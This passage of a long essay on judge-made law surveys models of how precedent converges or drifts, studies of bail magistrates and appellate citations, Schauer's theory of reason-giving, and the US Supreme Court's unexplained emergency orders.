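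| Rule | Owner wrongly escapes paying | Owner wrongly has to pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temper only | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Crowding added by an unbiased judge | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Crowding added by a judge who favours owners | 16% | 1% | 17% |

Even the biased judge makes the law more accurate overall, because the new rule depends on a fact that the old one left out. But bite victims are worse off. If wrongly excusing an owner does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as wrongly holding one liable, the old rule was better.

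Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that judges who favour victims are as common as judges who favour owners. The biases cancel out when averaged over every order in which the judges might appear, and the benefit of the extra fact remains, at least if changing the law takes little effort. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the "Cardozo Theorem", after Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote more than a decade before *Pokora* that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another".

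Improvement on average is a much weaker result than Posner's hypothesis. In the model, the law reaches the best possible rule only if every judge is unbiased, changing the law takes little effort, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The last condition is needed because the first judge picks the best limit for temper alone, and later judges inherit that limit even though it is usually not the best starting point for a rule that also includes crowding.

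Some disagreement among judges helps rules improve. Distinguishing a precedent takes work, so judges who roughly agree with a crude rule may leave it alone, while a judge who dislikes it will make the effort and bring in the missing fact. If judges disagree too strongly, their biases do more damage. Gennaioli and Shleifer therefore expect the best results in fields such as contract and corporate law, and worse ones in highly political fields. That is not encouraging for constitutional rights, many of which are politically divisive. Gennaioli and Shleifer also found that rules don't tend to improve if judges simply overrule each other, since replacing one limit on temper with another adds no new fact.

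The theorem assumes that biased judges dislike every mistake, even those that help their preferred side, though they dislike those less. A judge who cared only about protecting owners could set both crowding limits at 1, and then practically no owner would pay. The law would be wrong in half of all situations, twice as many as before anyone distinguished the precedent. The theorem also depends on the biases being evenly balanced. If most of a country's judges lean the same way, averaging their decisions will preserve the lean.

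### Changing the law in small steps

In that model, any change a judge is allowed to make takes the same effort. Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, assume instead that a bigger departure takes more effort, because the judge has to write an opinion that presents the result as consistent with earlier cases. The cost rises with the square of the change, so each judge moves the law only part of the way:

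new limit = (judge's preferred limit + *c* × old limit) / (1 + *c*)

Here *c* measures how hard it is to justify a change. If *c* is 3, each judge moves the limit a quarter of the way towards the limit they prefer. Starting from 0.5, a judge who wants 0.9 moves the limit to 0.6, and the next judge, who wants 0.1, moves it to 0.475. If judges could ignore the old limit, it would jump to 0.9 and then to 0.1.

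As long as judges can observe only the dog's temper, the limit never settles. It varies around the average of the judges' preferences, but less than the preferences themselves do. With *c* at 3, the limit's typical distance from the average is about 38 percent of the preferences' typical distance. Once judges can also observe crowding, all the judges in the model want to remove the remaining mistakes, and they gradually do so until none are left.

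The difficulty of changing the law is therefore useful while judges lack information, because it stops any one of them from pulling the law far in one direction, but once they have the information it only delays an improvement that everyone wants. Fernandez and Ponzetto also find a drawback to reasoning by analogy between different areas of law. Borrowing makes both areas more predictable, but the shared rule tends to be a compromise that suits neither exactly. The *Mathews* test, which covers both disability payments and towed cars, may have this problem.

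In both models, judges know the right answer once they see the relevant facts. Steven Callander and Tom Clark drop that assumption in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (2017). Their judges do not know in advance how facts relate to good outcomes, and learn this one case at a time. A decision reveals the answer for its own facts and gives a hint about similar facts, but the hint is less reliable the more the facts differ. What a court learns therefore depends on which cases it happens to hear, and two courts with the same aims could develop different law.

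### Higher courts that want control

A supreme court decides very few cases, so lower courts determine most outcomes. Jeffrey Lax and other political scientists have modelled the choice between rules and standards as a way for higher courts to control lower ones. The lower-court judges in these models generally follow the law but use any discretion it leaves them to pursue their own preferences, so a rule restrains them more than a standard does.

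In *A Dynamic Model of Doctrinal Choice*, Baker and Kim (2012) model repeated dealings between the two courts and use confessions to illustrate the choice between a standard and a rule. The U.S. Supreme Court could adopt a standard that asks lower courts whether a confession was voluntary in all the circumstances, or a rule that excludes any confession a suspect made in custody without a warning. If a driver confesses at the side of a public road, a judge who thinks the public setting matters can take it into account under the standard, but under the rule has to argue that the roadside is not custody, which takes more work and invites criticism.

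In the model, when the Supreme Court issues a standard, lower courts try to consider new facts only when the Supreme Court would want them to, but they sometimes guess wrong. The Supreme Court sees the bad results but cannot tell honest mistakes from disobedience, so it responds with a more rule-like command for a while. That command also produces bad results, because lower courts cannot easily adapt it to new circumstances, and the Supreme Court eventually returns to a standard.

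The law can therefore swing back and forth between rules and standards even if no judge retires or changes their mind. *Miranda* replaced a standard with a rule, while *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) replaced the fixed trimesters of *Roe v. Wade* with a test of "undue burden" on the right to abortion. (The Court overruled both abortion decisions in 2022.) Such changes may have other causes, such as new justices with different views. Conflict between courts isn't needed to explain *Pokora*, since the old rule was dangerous at some crossings. But if Baker and Kim are right, a recent change from a standard to a rule is weak evidence that the law has improved.

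### Litigants who choose the cases

The cases that reach a supreme court are not a random sample, partly because of *strategic litigation*, in which lawyers bring a case mainly to change the law for other people. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, for example, lawyers used a case about schools to try to undermine racial segregation more widely. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) models the lower court as a learning program that works out a rule from the higher court's decisions. In the model, the litigant knows how both courts decide and chooses which cases to bring.

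In the simplest version, cases differ in one quantity and the lower court copies the result of the most similar precedent. Marlow's precedents hold that four days is prompt and nine is too long, so lower courts would draw the line halfway, at 6.5 days. The supreme court would draw it at six, but has never had the opportunity to say so.

A police association could bring a case about a wait of 5.9 days. The supreme court would call that prompt, and lower courts would move their line to 7.45 days, halfway between 5.9 and nine. A group representing car owners could instead bring a case about 6.1 days and win, which would move the line to 5.05. The supreme court would decide each case according to its own view, but lower courts would apply a limit almost a day and a half too high or almost a day too low. If both groups brought their cases, the line would be at six. Organised lawyers on both sides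 might give lower courts a more accurate picture of the supreme court's view than one side alone.

Timing also matters. Once the supreme court has held that seven days is too long, the police association cannot raise the line above 6.5 days unless the court overrules itself. Dutz and colleagues show that a litigant who always brings the most helpful case available can permanently harm their own cause in this way. They also show that it can make sense to bring a case that is certain to lose, because lower courts may draw a lesson from it that helps the litigant in many other cases.

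When cases differ in several quantities, the lower court in the model separates wins from losses with a straight boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest precedents on each side. The litigant can then produce any possible boundary with two well-chosen cases. If some old precedents conflict with the supreme court's current views, the litigant may need more, up to 2n + 1 cases for n quantities (21 cases for ten quantities).

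These numbers overstate the power of real lawyers, who have to wait for clients with suitable facts and can only guess what judges will do. Dutz and colleagues describe the model as highly simplified. But it exposes a weakness in the Cardozo Theorem, which relies on biases cancelling out across judges who arrive in no particular order. A litigant who can choose when to appeal, and in front of which judges, has no reason to let that happen.

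### Did a commercial rule settle down?

Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Andrei Shleifer tested the optimistic view in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010). They studied the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money, without injury to anyone or damage to other property. If a builder's bad work makes an office less valuable, for example, the owner usually has to rely on the contract. They collected 461 decisions by state appeals courts in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005.

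The law developed differently in different states and did not settle in those 35 years. This is awkward for the theories because construction disputes are commercial and not especially political, the sort of case in which Gennaioli and Shleifer expected judge-made law to do well. Two of the three researchers had also helped to develop the optimistic theories. Their result does not rule out some improvement within individual states, but it is hard to see how courts could all have been approaching the best answer to the same question while their answers remained different.

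### Two centuries of citations

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Common Law Ages*, studied 3,976,542 American opinions from 1800 to 2000. They measured how far each decision broke with the past by looking at what later opinions cited. If later judges cite a decision without the older cases it relied on, it has probably replaced them. If they cite it together with those cases, it has probably added to them. The score is

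*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

where *i* is the number of later opinions that cite only the decision, *j* the number that cite both it and its predecessors, and *k* the number that cite only the predecessors. With 50, 20 and 30 opinions in those groups, *D* would be 0.3. *Brown* scores 0.33, whereas *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which had allowed segregation, scores 0.03.

Average scores fell steeply during the 19th century and more slowly in the 20th. Scores for federal cases rose briefly around the 1870s, when courts were dealing with the aftermath of the Civil War. US Supreme Court decisions scored on average more than three times as high as those of lower federal courts, and the Court's scores rose several times in the late 20th century.

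Lee and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that judges have too much precedent to read and may prefer to follow what already exists. The total number of published cases grew roughly with the population raised to the power 1.74, so a doubling of the population went with more than three times as many cases. The other is political division on the Supreme Court, which makes it harder for lower courts to predict what the justices will accept.

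The evidence for overload is mixed. Over the full two centuries, courts with more accumulated cases issued less disruptive decisions. But in an analysis of 1937 to 2000 that also included the justices' politics, the effect of case volume almost disappeared, while greater division among the justices was still associated with less disruptive decisions. It is unclear whether the results differ because of the periods or the factors included, and neither analysis can establish a cause.

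A low score also does not mean that the law has stopped developing, because later judges often cite a precedent together with the cases that distinguished it. Judges applying the 48-hour rule, for example, still have reason to cite *Gerstein* along with *McLaughlin*, even though *McLaughlin* set the 48-hour limit. This measure would not distinguish the gradual refinement that economists have modelled from inertia. The results suggest that courts now replace older law less often, but they are weaker evidence that courts have stopped improving it.

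### Do individual judges follow formulas?

Judges may also form their own rules without writing them into the law. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether to release people on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require money first. In misdemeanour cases, they may require money only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the person might flee or endanger the public, a standard that leaves a good deal to their judgment.

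The researchers fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's record of decisions. A tree predicts a decision from the answers to at most five successive yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions it was tested on.

That figure excludes about 18 percent of the cases. The researchers had first removed every case that none of a magistrate's best-fitting trees could predict. A tree that is right in 90 percent of the remaining cases is right in only about 74 percent of the original ones. Before the removal, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 61 percent for one magistrate to 99 percent for another.

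Manchanda and colleagues justify removing the cases by citing a sample of 100 of them, all of which involved errors on forms, charges in other counties, or details that the database did not contain. But the missing details included how violent an assault had been, and a standard exists partly so that judges can consider such details. Leaving these cases out makes the magistrates' decisions look more formulaic than they are.

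The inconsistency between magistrates is more troubling. The results of two similar cases matched 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did. The trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite predictions in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Facts missing from the database may explain some of the difference, but they would also affect comparisons within one magistrate's cases.

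Many magistrates seem to have developed fairly stable habits, but no common rule, from experience with thousands of cases. A magistrate's bail decision does not bind the next magistrate, and the reasons are often a few lines on a form. A defendant has little chance of finding out that one magistrate treats young people more strictly than another, let alone of challenging it. This resembles Coenen's worry about a judge who privately trusts one dog-training agency, except that here 21 judges have different habits.

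### What makes case law converge, drift or freeze

Judges who repeatedly decide similar cases will not converge unless they learn about each other's decisions and have some reason to follow them. The bail magistrates had little such information and little reason to follow it. Even binding precedent may produce agreement only within one court system. The economic loss rule, for example, did not settle across the states. For judges to converge on a good rule, new cases must also bring in facts that matter, and judges must care about mistakes even when those mistakes help the side they prefer.

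Case law drifts when judges replace each other's answers without learning anything new, when a higher court keeps tightening and loosening its control, or when one side has most of the influence over which cases come up. Drift can be hard to distinguish from learning. *Gant*, for example, looks like a lesson learned from car searches under *Belton*, but the narrow vote suggests a different set of justices might have kept the old rule.

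A rule stops changing when revising it would take more effort than any judge thinks the revision is worth. This is most likely with a precise rule that works tolerably well, such as the 48-hour limit. The early cases then matter a great deal, because a court that turns a standard into a rule after two or three cases may build in whatever was unusual about them. Later judges can add exceptions more easily than they can change where the rule draws the line.

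## What must an adjudicator explain, and what happens when it does not?

Suppose a bail magistrate in Harris County wrote that a defendant must pay bail because she is 22 and people that age often miss court. The magistrate could hardly release the next 22-year-old on only a promise to appear without explaining how he differed. Schauer built a theory of reason-giving on this observation.

### Why a reason commits whoever gives it

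Schauer published the theory in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and restated it in his introduction to legal reasoning. The argument has four steps:

1. A reason is more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he carries one whenever the forecast is for rain.
2. Anyone who gives a reason therefore takes on a commitment about other cases. If you tell a friend that you support Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, the friend can fairly ask you to support another charity that does the same.
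3. The commitment is only presumptive. You can answer that the second charity is different in some way or that you have run out of money, but you owe your friend an answer.
4. Other people rely on stated reasons, much as they rely on promises, so it is unfair to drop a reason when it becomes inconvenient.

When a court explains a decision, it also partly decides future cases. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives. It explained that such laws invade privacy, and later litigants relied on privacy in disputes unrelated to contraception.

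Courts don't always keep these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let judges enforce agreements that barred black families from buying houses. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, not private people, but the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when a court enforces it. By that reasoning, a state would also violate the Constitution by enforcing a racist's will, or by removing a trespasser whom the owner excluded because of his race. The Court never accepted those results. Schauer explains that when lawyers call a decision "unprincipled", they usually mean that the court gave a reason it was unwilling to follow in later cases.

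A court that gives a reason is committed to it even if the judge didn't actually rely on it, because lawyers in the next case can hold the court to its words. Schauer thinks the importance of judicial candour is exaggerated. Still, a judge who never believed a reason has less motive to stand by it.

### Reasons that commit to very little

A judge can try to avoid the commitment that normally comes with giving a reason by making the reason very narrow, but a reason that really applies to only one case does little more than repeat the result. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the Supreme Court stopped a recount of Florida's presidential votes, partly because different counties judged unclear ballots by different standards. That reason could apply to many American elections, since counties often use different equipment and procedures, but the majority wrote that its consideration was "limited to the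 present circumstances".

Vague reasons can also limit what a ruling settles. A ruling that Ames's hearing was "not prompt in all the circumstances" would settle only identical cases, like the vaguer opinion about Suzie Q. Schauer's first step holds in both examples, but it has little practical effect if no identical case will arise. A duty to give reasons therefore achieves little unless somebody can reject inadequate ones.

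Courts also have legitimate grounds for caution, because a broad, precise reason commits them to results in cases whose facts they cannot foresee. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the Supreme Court should usually decide narrowly for this reason. Schauer replied that the Court should give lower courts more guidance because it hears so few cases.

### Agencies that must stand by their reasons

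Several legal systems have made reasons compulsory for some deciders, and the consequences of inadequate reasons differ.

| Who owes reasons | How full they must be | What a court does if they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Enough to show what the agency relied on and how the facts support its choice | Normally sends the decision back to the agency |
| Canadian administrative bodies, where fairness or a statute requires reasons | Responsive to the main arguments, and fuller when more is at stake | Usually sends the decision back |
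| Courts in countries bound by the European Convention | Clear about the main grounds, without answering every argument | The Strasbourg court finds a violation and may award money, but cannot quash the judgment |
| Institutions and agencies of the European Union | Clear enough for the person to contest the decision and a judge to review it | The EU courts annul the decision |

The American rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering how to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred stock. The commission refused to let them exchange that stock on the same terms as other shareholders, saying that earlier court decisions about fiduciaries required this. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not. The commission's lawyers defended the result on other grounds, but the Court refused to consider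 those grounds because the commission itself had not relied on them.

The commission then reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience of reorganisations, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, quoting a line he attributed to Mark Twain: "The more you explain it, the more I don't understand it." The managers had gained nothing, but the *Chenery* rule had made the commissioners, rather than their lawyers, take responsibility for a reason that they would have to apply to other companies.

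An appeals court may uphold a trial judge's judgment on any ground the record supports, so trial judges are treated more leniently than agencies. The usual explanation is that Congress gives certain choices to agencies, and a court that supplied a better reason would be making the agency's choice for it. When an appeals court reviews a trial judge's judgment, it already decides questions of law for itself.

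*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) dealt with how good an agency's reasons must be. In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency cancelled a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It explained that manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach, so the requirement might save few lives. The Supreme Court pointed out that this was no reason to give up on airbags, which the agency had not discussed. It sent the matter back to the agency and held that an explanation fails if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. The case concerned a general regulation, but courts apply the same test when an agency decides an individual's case. Critics complain that agencies now spend years preparing explanations that can survive a lawsuit.

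American courts can reject an official's stated reason because it isn't the real one. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and had looked for a department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that his explanation "seems to have been contrived", and the question did not appear on the census. Such rulings are rare, partly because judges don't usually see how an official reached a decision.

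Canada's leading case is *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies who lived there under stolen names. Birth in Canada normally makes a person Canadian, but an official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of a foreign government's employees. The Supreme Court of Canada found that decision unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covers only employees with diplomatic privileges, such as embassy staff. The court did not send the case back, since it found only one answer reasonable, and Vavilov kept his citizenship.

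The Canadian court also said that administrative bodies don't have to follow their own earlier decisions as courts do, but must explain any departure from a long-standing practice. This turns Schauer's third step into a legal duty, so a person can point to what the body did before and demand an explanation for the change.

### Courts and juries in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention guarantees a fair hearing but does not mention reasons. The Strasbourg court derived the duty to give them from what a losing party needs to appeal. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), a military appeals court had convicted an air force captain of disclosing secrets. It read out its verdict without the grounds, and he had five days to appeal. He received the full text only after the deadline, and Greece's highest court rejected his appeal as too vague. The Strasbourg court found a violation because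 courts must indicate "with sufficient clarity" the grounds for their decisions.

Judges must answer any argument that could decide the case, but they don't have to answer every argument. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant had argued that his landlord sued too late. An appeals court ordered his eviction without addressing that argument, and the European Court of Human Rights could not tell whether the judges had rejected it or overlooked it.

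Juries are an awkward case because they often give no reasons for their verdicts. Schauer gives two defences of this silence. Twelve people may agree on a verdict without agreeing on why, and a jury's vote, like a citizen's secret ballot, is not normally open to outside scrutiny. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Strasbourg court accepted that juries need not give reasons as long as the accused can understand the verdict. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of the murder of a politician and the attempted murder of the politician's partner. It answered yes to four questions, which asked only whether he was guilty of each crime and whether he had planned it. There were seven other defendants, and he could not tell from the questions what he was supposed to have done. The court found a violation of his right to a fair trial. More precise questions, or a judge's directions to the jury,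 could have made up for the missing reasons.

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states the duty to give reasons, but applies only to the EU's own administration. The duty has been hardest to apply to sanctions against suspected terrorists, where officials want to keep their evidence secret. The EU had frozen the assets of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, and in 2013 its Court of Justice required "individual, specific and concrete reasons" for doing so. The court found that one of the allegations against him was too vague to answer and that the authorities had produced no evidence for the others. It also held that when security prevents officials from showing evidence to the person concerned, its judges must still be able to see it and decide whether the secrecy is justified.

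### Unpublished opinions

Some courts give reasons but do not let those reasons bind them in later cases. According to Schauer, appeals filed in the US federal appeals courts rose by 110 percent between 1986 and 2008 while the number of judges rose by 15 percent, which works out to about 83 percent more appeals per judge. The courts coped partly by deciding easy cases with unpublished opinions, which their rules did not treat as precedent. Many of the easy cases come from prisoners, who usually have free lawyers and little to lose by appealing.

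In 2000 a panel of the federal appeals court in St Louis briefly declared this practice unconstitutional. Faye Anastasoff's claim for a tax refund had arrived one day late, and she argued that the date she mailed it should count. The court had rejected that argument in an unpublished opinion eight years earlier. Judge Richard Arnold wrote in *Anastasoff v. United States* that the earlier decision bound the panel, so she lost. In his view, the "judicial power" that the Constitution gives to federal courts includes a duty to follow past decisions, and judges cannot choose which ones to exempt. If courts had too many cases to decide each one properly, he wrote, the remedy was to appoint more judges or accept delays rather than create an "underground body of law". The government later paid Anastasoff her refund, and the full court withdrew the opinion because there was no longer a dispute, which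 ended its force as precedent.

Judge Alex Kozinski answered him the next year in *Hart v. Massanari*, after a lawyer in California had cited an unpublished opinion in breach of the court's rules. Kozinski argued that judges at the time of the founding had not regarded every decision as binding. He also explained why a precedent takes much longer to write than a decision meant only for the parties, who already know the facts and need only the result and a brief explanation. The judge has to give strangers to the case a full account of the facts and consider how each phrase might apply to situations that nobody has argued about. If every routine decision were a precedent, he argued, judges would have less time for the important ones and lawyers would have more trouble finding them.

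Kozinski's argument is convincing for routine cases, but the judges who decide a case also decide whether it is routine. In 2015 Justice Clarence Thomas complained about a criminal case in which a federal appeals court had issued a 39-page unpublished opinion over a dissent. He found it hard to imagine a reason for leaving it unpublished except to avoid making binding law.

A national rule settled part of the dispute by allowing lawyers to cite unpublished opinions issued since the start of 2007 in any federal appeals court, but each court still decides how much weight those opinions carry. A lawyer can now show a court how it treated a similar person and ask what is different this time. The judges can still rule the other way, but it is harder for them to do so without noticing the inconsistency.

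### Law that only the government could read

Unpublished opinions are at least available to anyone who looks for them, but for many years the opinions of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court were not. Congress created this court in 1978 to decide whether the government may conduct surveillance of foreign spies and terrorists. It normally hears only the government's side, because the people under surveillance are not supposed to know about it.

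A statute allowed the government to obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court ordered phone companies to hand over the records of nearly all their customers' calls, on the theory that the whole collection was relevant because investigators could search it for terrorists' contacts. "Relevant" is a standard, and the court had given it a definite meaning that nobody would have guessed from the statute. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. By then the court had been renewing its orders for seven years, but it did not write an opinion explaining why the statute allowed the programme until August 2013. In that opinion, the judge relied on earlier secret rulings about the bulk collection of email records.

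In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, after hearing arguments from both sides, held that the word "relevant" did not have so broad a meaning. A few weeks later Congress ended the bulk programme and changed the surveillance court's procedures. The Director of National Intelligence must now review every decision that contains a "significant construction or interpretation" of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. Officials may black out sensitive passages. If they withhold a whole opinion for national security reasons, they must publish a summary of its legal content. The surveillance court can also call on a panel of outside lawyers to argue when a question is new.

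The case for secrecy is that an opinion can reveal whom the government is watching and how. This justifies hiding names and techniques but seldom the meaning of a statute, as the court showed when it published the 2013 opinion within weeks. Critics also point out that the executive branch still decides which interpretations count as significant. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the public has a constitutional right to see the surveillance court's opinions, over a dissent by Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor.

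### Orders that guide without explaining

The US Supreme Court has recently expected lower courts to follow some orders that contain almost no reasoning. A party that loses in a lower court can ask the justices to suspend, or "stay", the ruling while the appeals continue. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* that the justices usually decide such requests quickly, from short briefs and without oral argument. They often issue only a few lines, without disclosing their reasons or votes. The orders are temporary in theory, but an election or a deportation may take place before the appeal ends.

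The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2026 that such orders had outnumbered argued cases for the first time in more than two decades of records. In the term that ended in October 2025, the Court issued 63 of them and decided 56 argued cases with signed opinions. The count leaves out procedural requests and death penalty cases. ProPublica found a public record for only 17 percent of the votes justices cast on these applications.

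The number of orders that could guide lower courts is probably smaller, because most requests fail. In *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, an issue of his newsletter about the Court, Stephen Vladeck used a broader definition and counted 116 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications that term, as of late July 2025. He counted only 25 cases in which the justices granted relief.

Two of that summer's cases concerned how far such orders bind other judges. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court let the president remove members of two independent agencies while their lawsuits continued, although Congress had protected them from dismissal without good cause. A trial judge later reinstated three members of a third agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court stayed that ruling and wrote that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the matter.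 Interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits", it added, but they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". Justice Kagan, dissenting, accused the majority of "layering nothing on nothing", because *Wilcox* had contained one sentence hinting at who would win and two about which side would suffer more in the meantime.

The lower courts had considered *Wilcox*. Vladeck notes that the trial judge relied on it when refusing the commissioners temporary relief, and distinguished it only in the final ruling. The Supreme Court answered that the two cases did not differ "in any pertinent respect". The next judge cannot tell from that answer what a pertinent difference would be.

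The second case, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Assn* (2025), involved roughly 800 cancelled research grants. In April the Court had explained in a short interim opinion that claims to enforce government grants belong in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. A trial judge nevertheless ruled for the researchers, stressing that the April decision was only temporary and citing its dissents. In August the Supreme Court stayed the part of his ruling that restored the grants. Only Justice Barrett agreed with the whole outcome, because four justices would have given the government everything it asked for and four would have given it nothing. Justice Gorsuch, joined only by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that judges "are never free to defy" the Court's decisions, and that the reasoning in an interim decision binds them.

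Trevor McFadden, a federal trial judge, and Vetan Kapoor, a Justice Department official, defend the precedential force of emergency rulings. McFadden and Kapoor (2026), in *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket*, divide them into three groups:

- If a majority explains why it is granting relief, its opinion binds lower courts.
- If the Court grants relief without a majority opinion, lower courts must follow only what it necessarily decided.
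- If the Court refuses relief without explanation, the refusal generally has no force as precedent.

McFadden and Kapoor argue that courts already treat emergency rulings as law. They were answering Bert Huang, a law professor who regards such a ruling as a prediction about the law, with no more authority than a draft opinion. In 2022 the Supreme Court called two emergency rulings "our precedent" in an argued case, and nearly 500 cases have cited a 2006 emergency opinion about late changes to voting procedures. These examples are good evidence for the first group, the rulings that came with opinions.

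Working out what the Court "necessarily decided" is much harder when it gave no reasons. In February 2021, without a majority opinion, the Court blocked California's pandemic limits on indoor worship. It then reversed an appeals court that had upheld one county's different restrictions, saying that the earlier order "clearly dictated" the result. In a speech that September, Justice Alito insisted that a ruling on an emergency application "is not a precedent".

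An unexplained stay can leave lower courts unsure how to decide later cases, as a dispute over Social Security records shows. A trial judge had barred staff of DOGE, a government efficiency unit, from seeing personal data about millions of Americans. The government asked the Supreme Court for a stay, arguing that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue, that there was no final agency decision for a court to review, and that the access was lawful. In June 2025 the justices listed the four factors that govern stays and said that, "after review", the factors favoured the government. They did not say which argument had persuaded them, so lower courts cannot tell whether plaintiffs with a clearer injury should win the next case, as they should if the first argument prevailed, or lose because the access was lawful.

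All fifteen judges of the federal appeals court in Virginia had to address that order in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Nine of them held that the plaintiffs could sue, which may or may not contradict the justices' view. The court nevertheless cancelled the trial judge's order. Vladeck's *220. Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent* describes the disagreement in the separate opinions. Six judges thought that interim orders bind lower courts at the preliminary stage of similar cases. Judge James Wynn, writing for five, accepted that such an order binds courts as to its result, but wrote that "without reasoning, its reach extends no further than its result".

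Judge Harvie Wilkinson defended the Supreme Court's practice. He wrote that only that court can make national law uniform, and that when lower courts are in disarray, a quick stay keeps things in place while they reflect. He conceded that overuse risks arbitrariness but thought the risks of underuse were "anarchic". Vladeck answers that an order without reasons does not give judges a uniform rule to apply. Wynn seems to have the stronger argument. A stay can settle what happens to one agency's records across the whole country, but judges cannot apply it consistently to a different agency if they don't know why the justices granted it.

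Justice Barrett has defended unexplained orders on different grounds. Writing a full opinion at an early stage "risks a lock-in effect", because the justices might feel committed to a hurried view when they hear the case properly. Schauer identifies this commitment as a cost of giving reasons, and it is serious when judges have had days instead of months. It justifies saying little, but it is an equally strong reason not to expect other courts to follow unexplained orders, since that would bind them while leaving the Court free. Vladeck argues that the justices should either explain an order or accept that it has no effect on other cases. A short, openly provisional reason might avoid most of the problem, as the April opinion about grants did when it told judges which court should hear the claims.

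The practice has been changing. By September 2026 the Court had issued opinions with four consecutive grants of relief, but it then stayed a trial judge's order about Missouri's congressional map without explanation. Vladeck (2026), in *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays*, thought the result was correct but objected that the Court gave no reasons.

The Shadow Docket Sunlight Act of 2025, a bill introduced in Congress, would require the Supreme Court to publish its reasons and each justice's vote when it grants or denies certain stays. The Court's order about Social Security records might satisfy the first requirement, since the Court listed four factors and said they favoured the government. A court can send an explanation like that back to an agency, but no court can send one back to the Supreme Court.

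## Do written reasons change what judges decide?

Many judges believe that writing down their reasons improves their decisions. They describe starting an opinion and discovering that their intended result "won't write" because they cannot find a sound argument for it. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Zhuang Liu, 2016), a dissertation based on experiments with Chinese judges, quotes several American judges on this, including Richard Posner, who wrote that reasoning can seem sound in a judge's head and "half-baked" on paper. Sceptics think that judges reach a result first and then compose reasons to fit it. If so, a duty to give reasons affects the text of opinions without changing the outcome of cases.

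Written reasons may be useful even if the sceptics are right. An appeals court can find mistakes in them, and judges in later cases can follow them, whether or not they reflect the judge's actual thinking. Most of the experiments concern only the immediate decision.

### One case, two generals

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was committing war crimes. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The only question was whether a conviction required proof that he had "specifically directed" his help at the crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not, so he would go free if the law required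 it.

The judges read short briefs on a tablet, looked up whatever else they wanted and wrote a paragraph of reasons. Without telling them, the researchers randomly varied two things:

- **The precedent.** Some judges received an earlier appeals decision that included specific direction in its definition of aiding and abetting. Others received one that rejected the requirement. Both were weak precedents, because one mentioned the point only in passing and the other concerned a commander who had helped members of his own army.
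- **The defendant.** Some judges read about a Serb general who mocked the tribunal and said he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Others read about a Croat general who expressed deep regret and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. None of this affects whether a general is guilty.

Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* lists every judge's decision:

| What the judge received | Upheld the conviction |
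|---|---|
| Precedent favouring the defence | 9 of 14 |
| Precedent favouring the prosecution | 11 of 18 |
| Sympathetic general | 7 of 17 |
| Unsympathetic general | 13 of 15 |

The precedent had no detectable effect, while the conviction rates for the two generals differed by about 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

The opinions gave no sign of this. Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and ten of them followed it. No judge gave the general's character as a reason. One mentioned the Croat's remorse, but only to set it aside.

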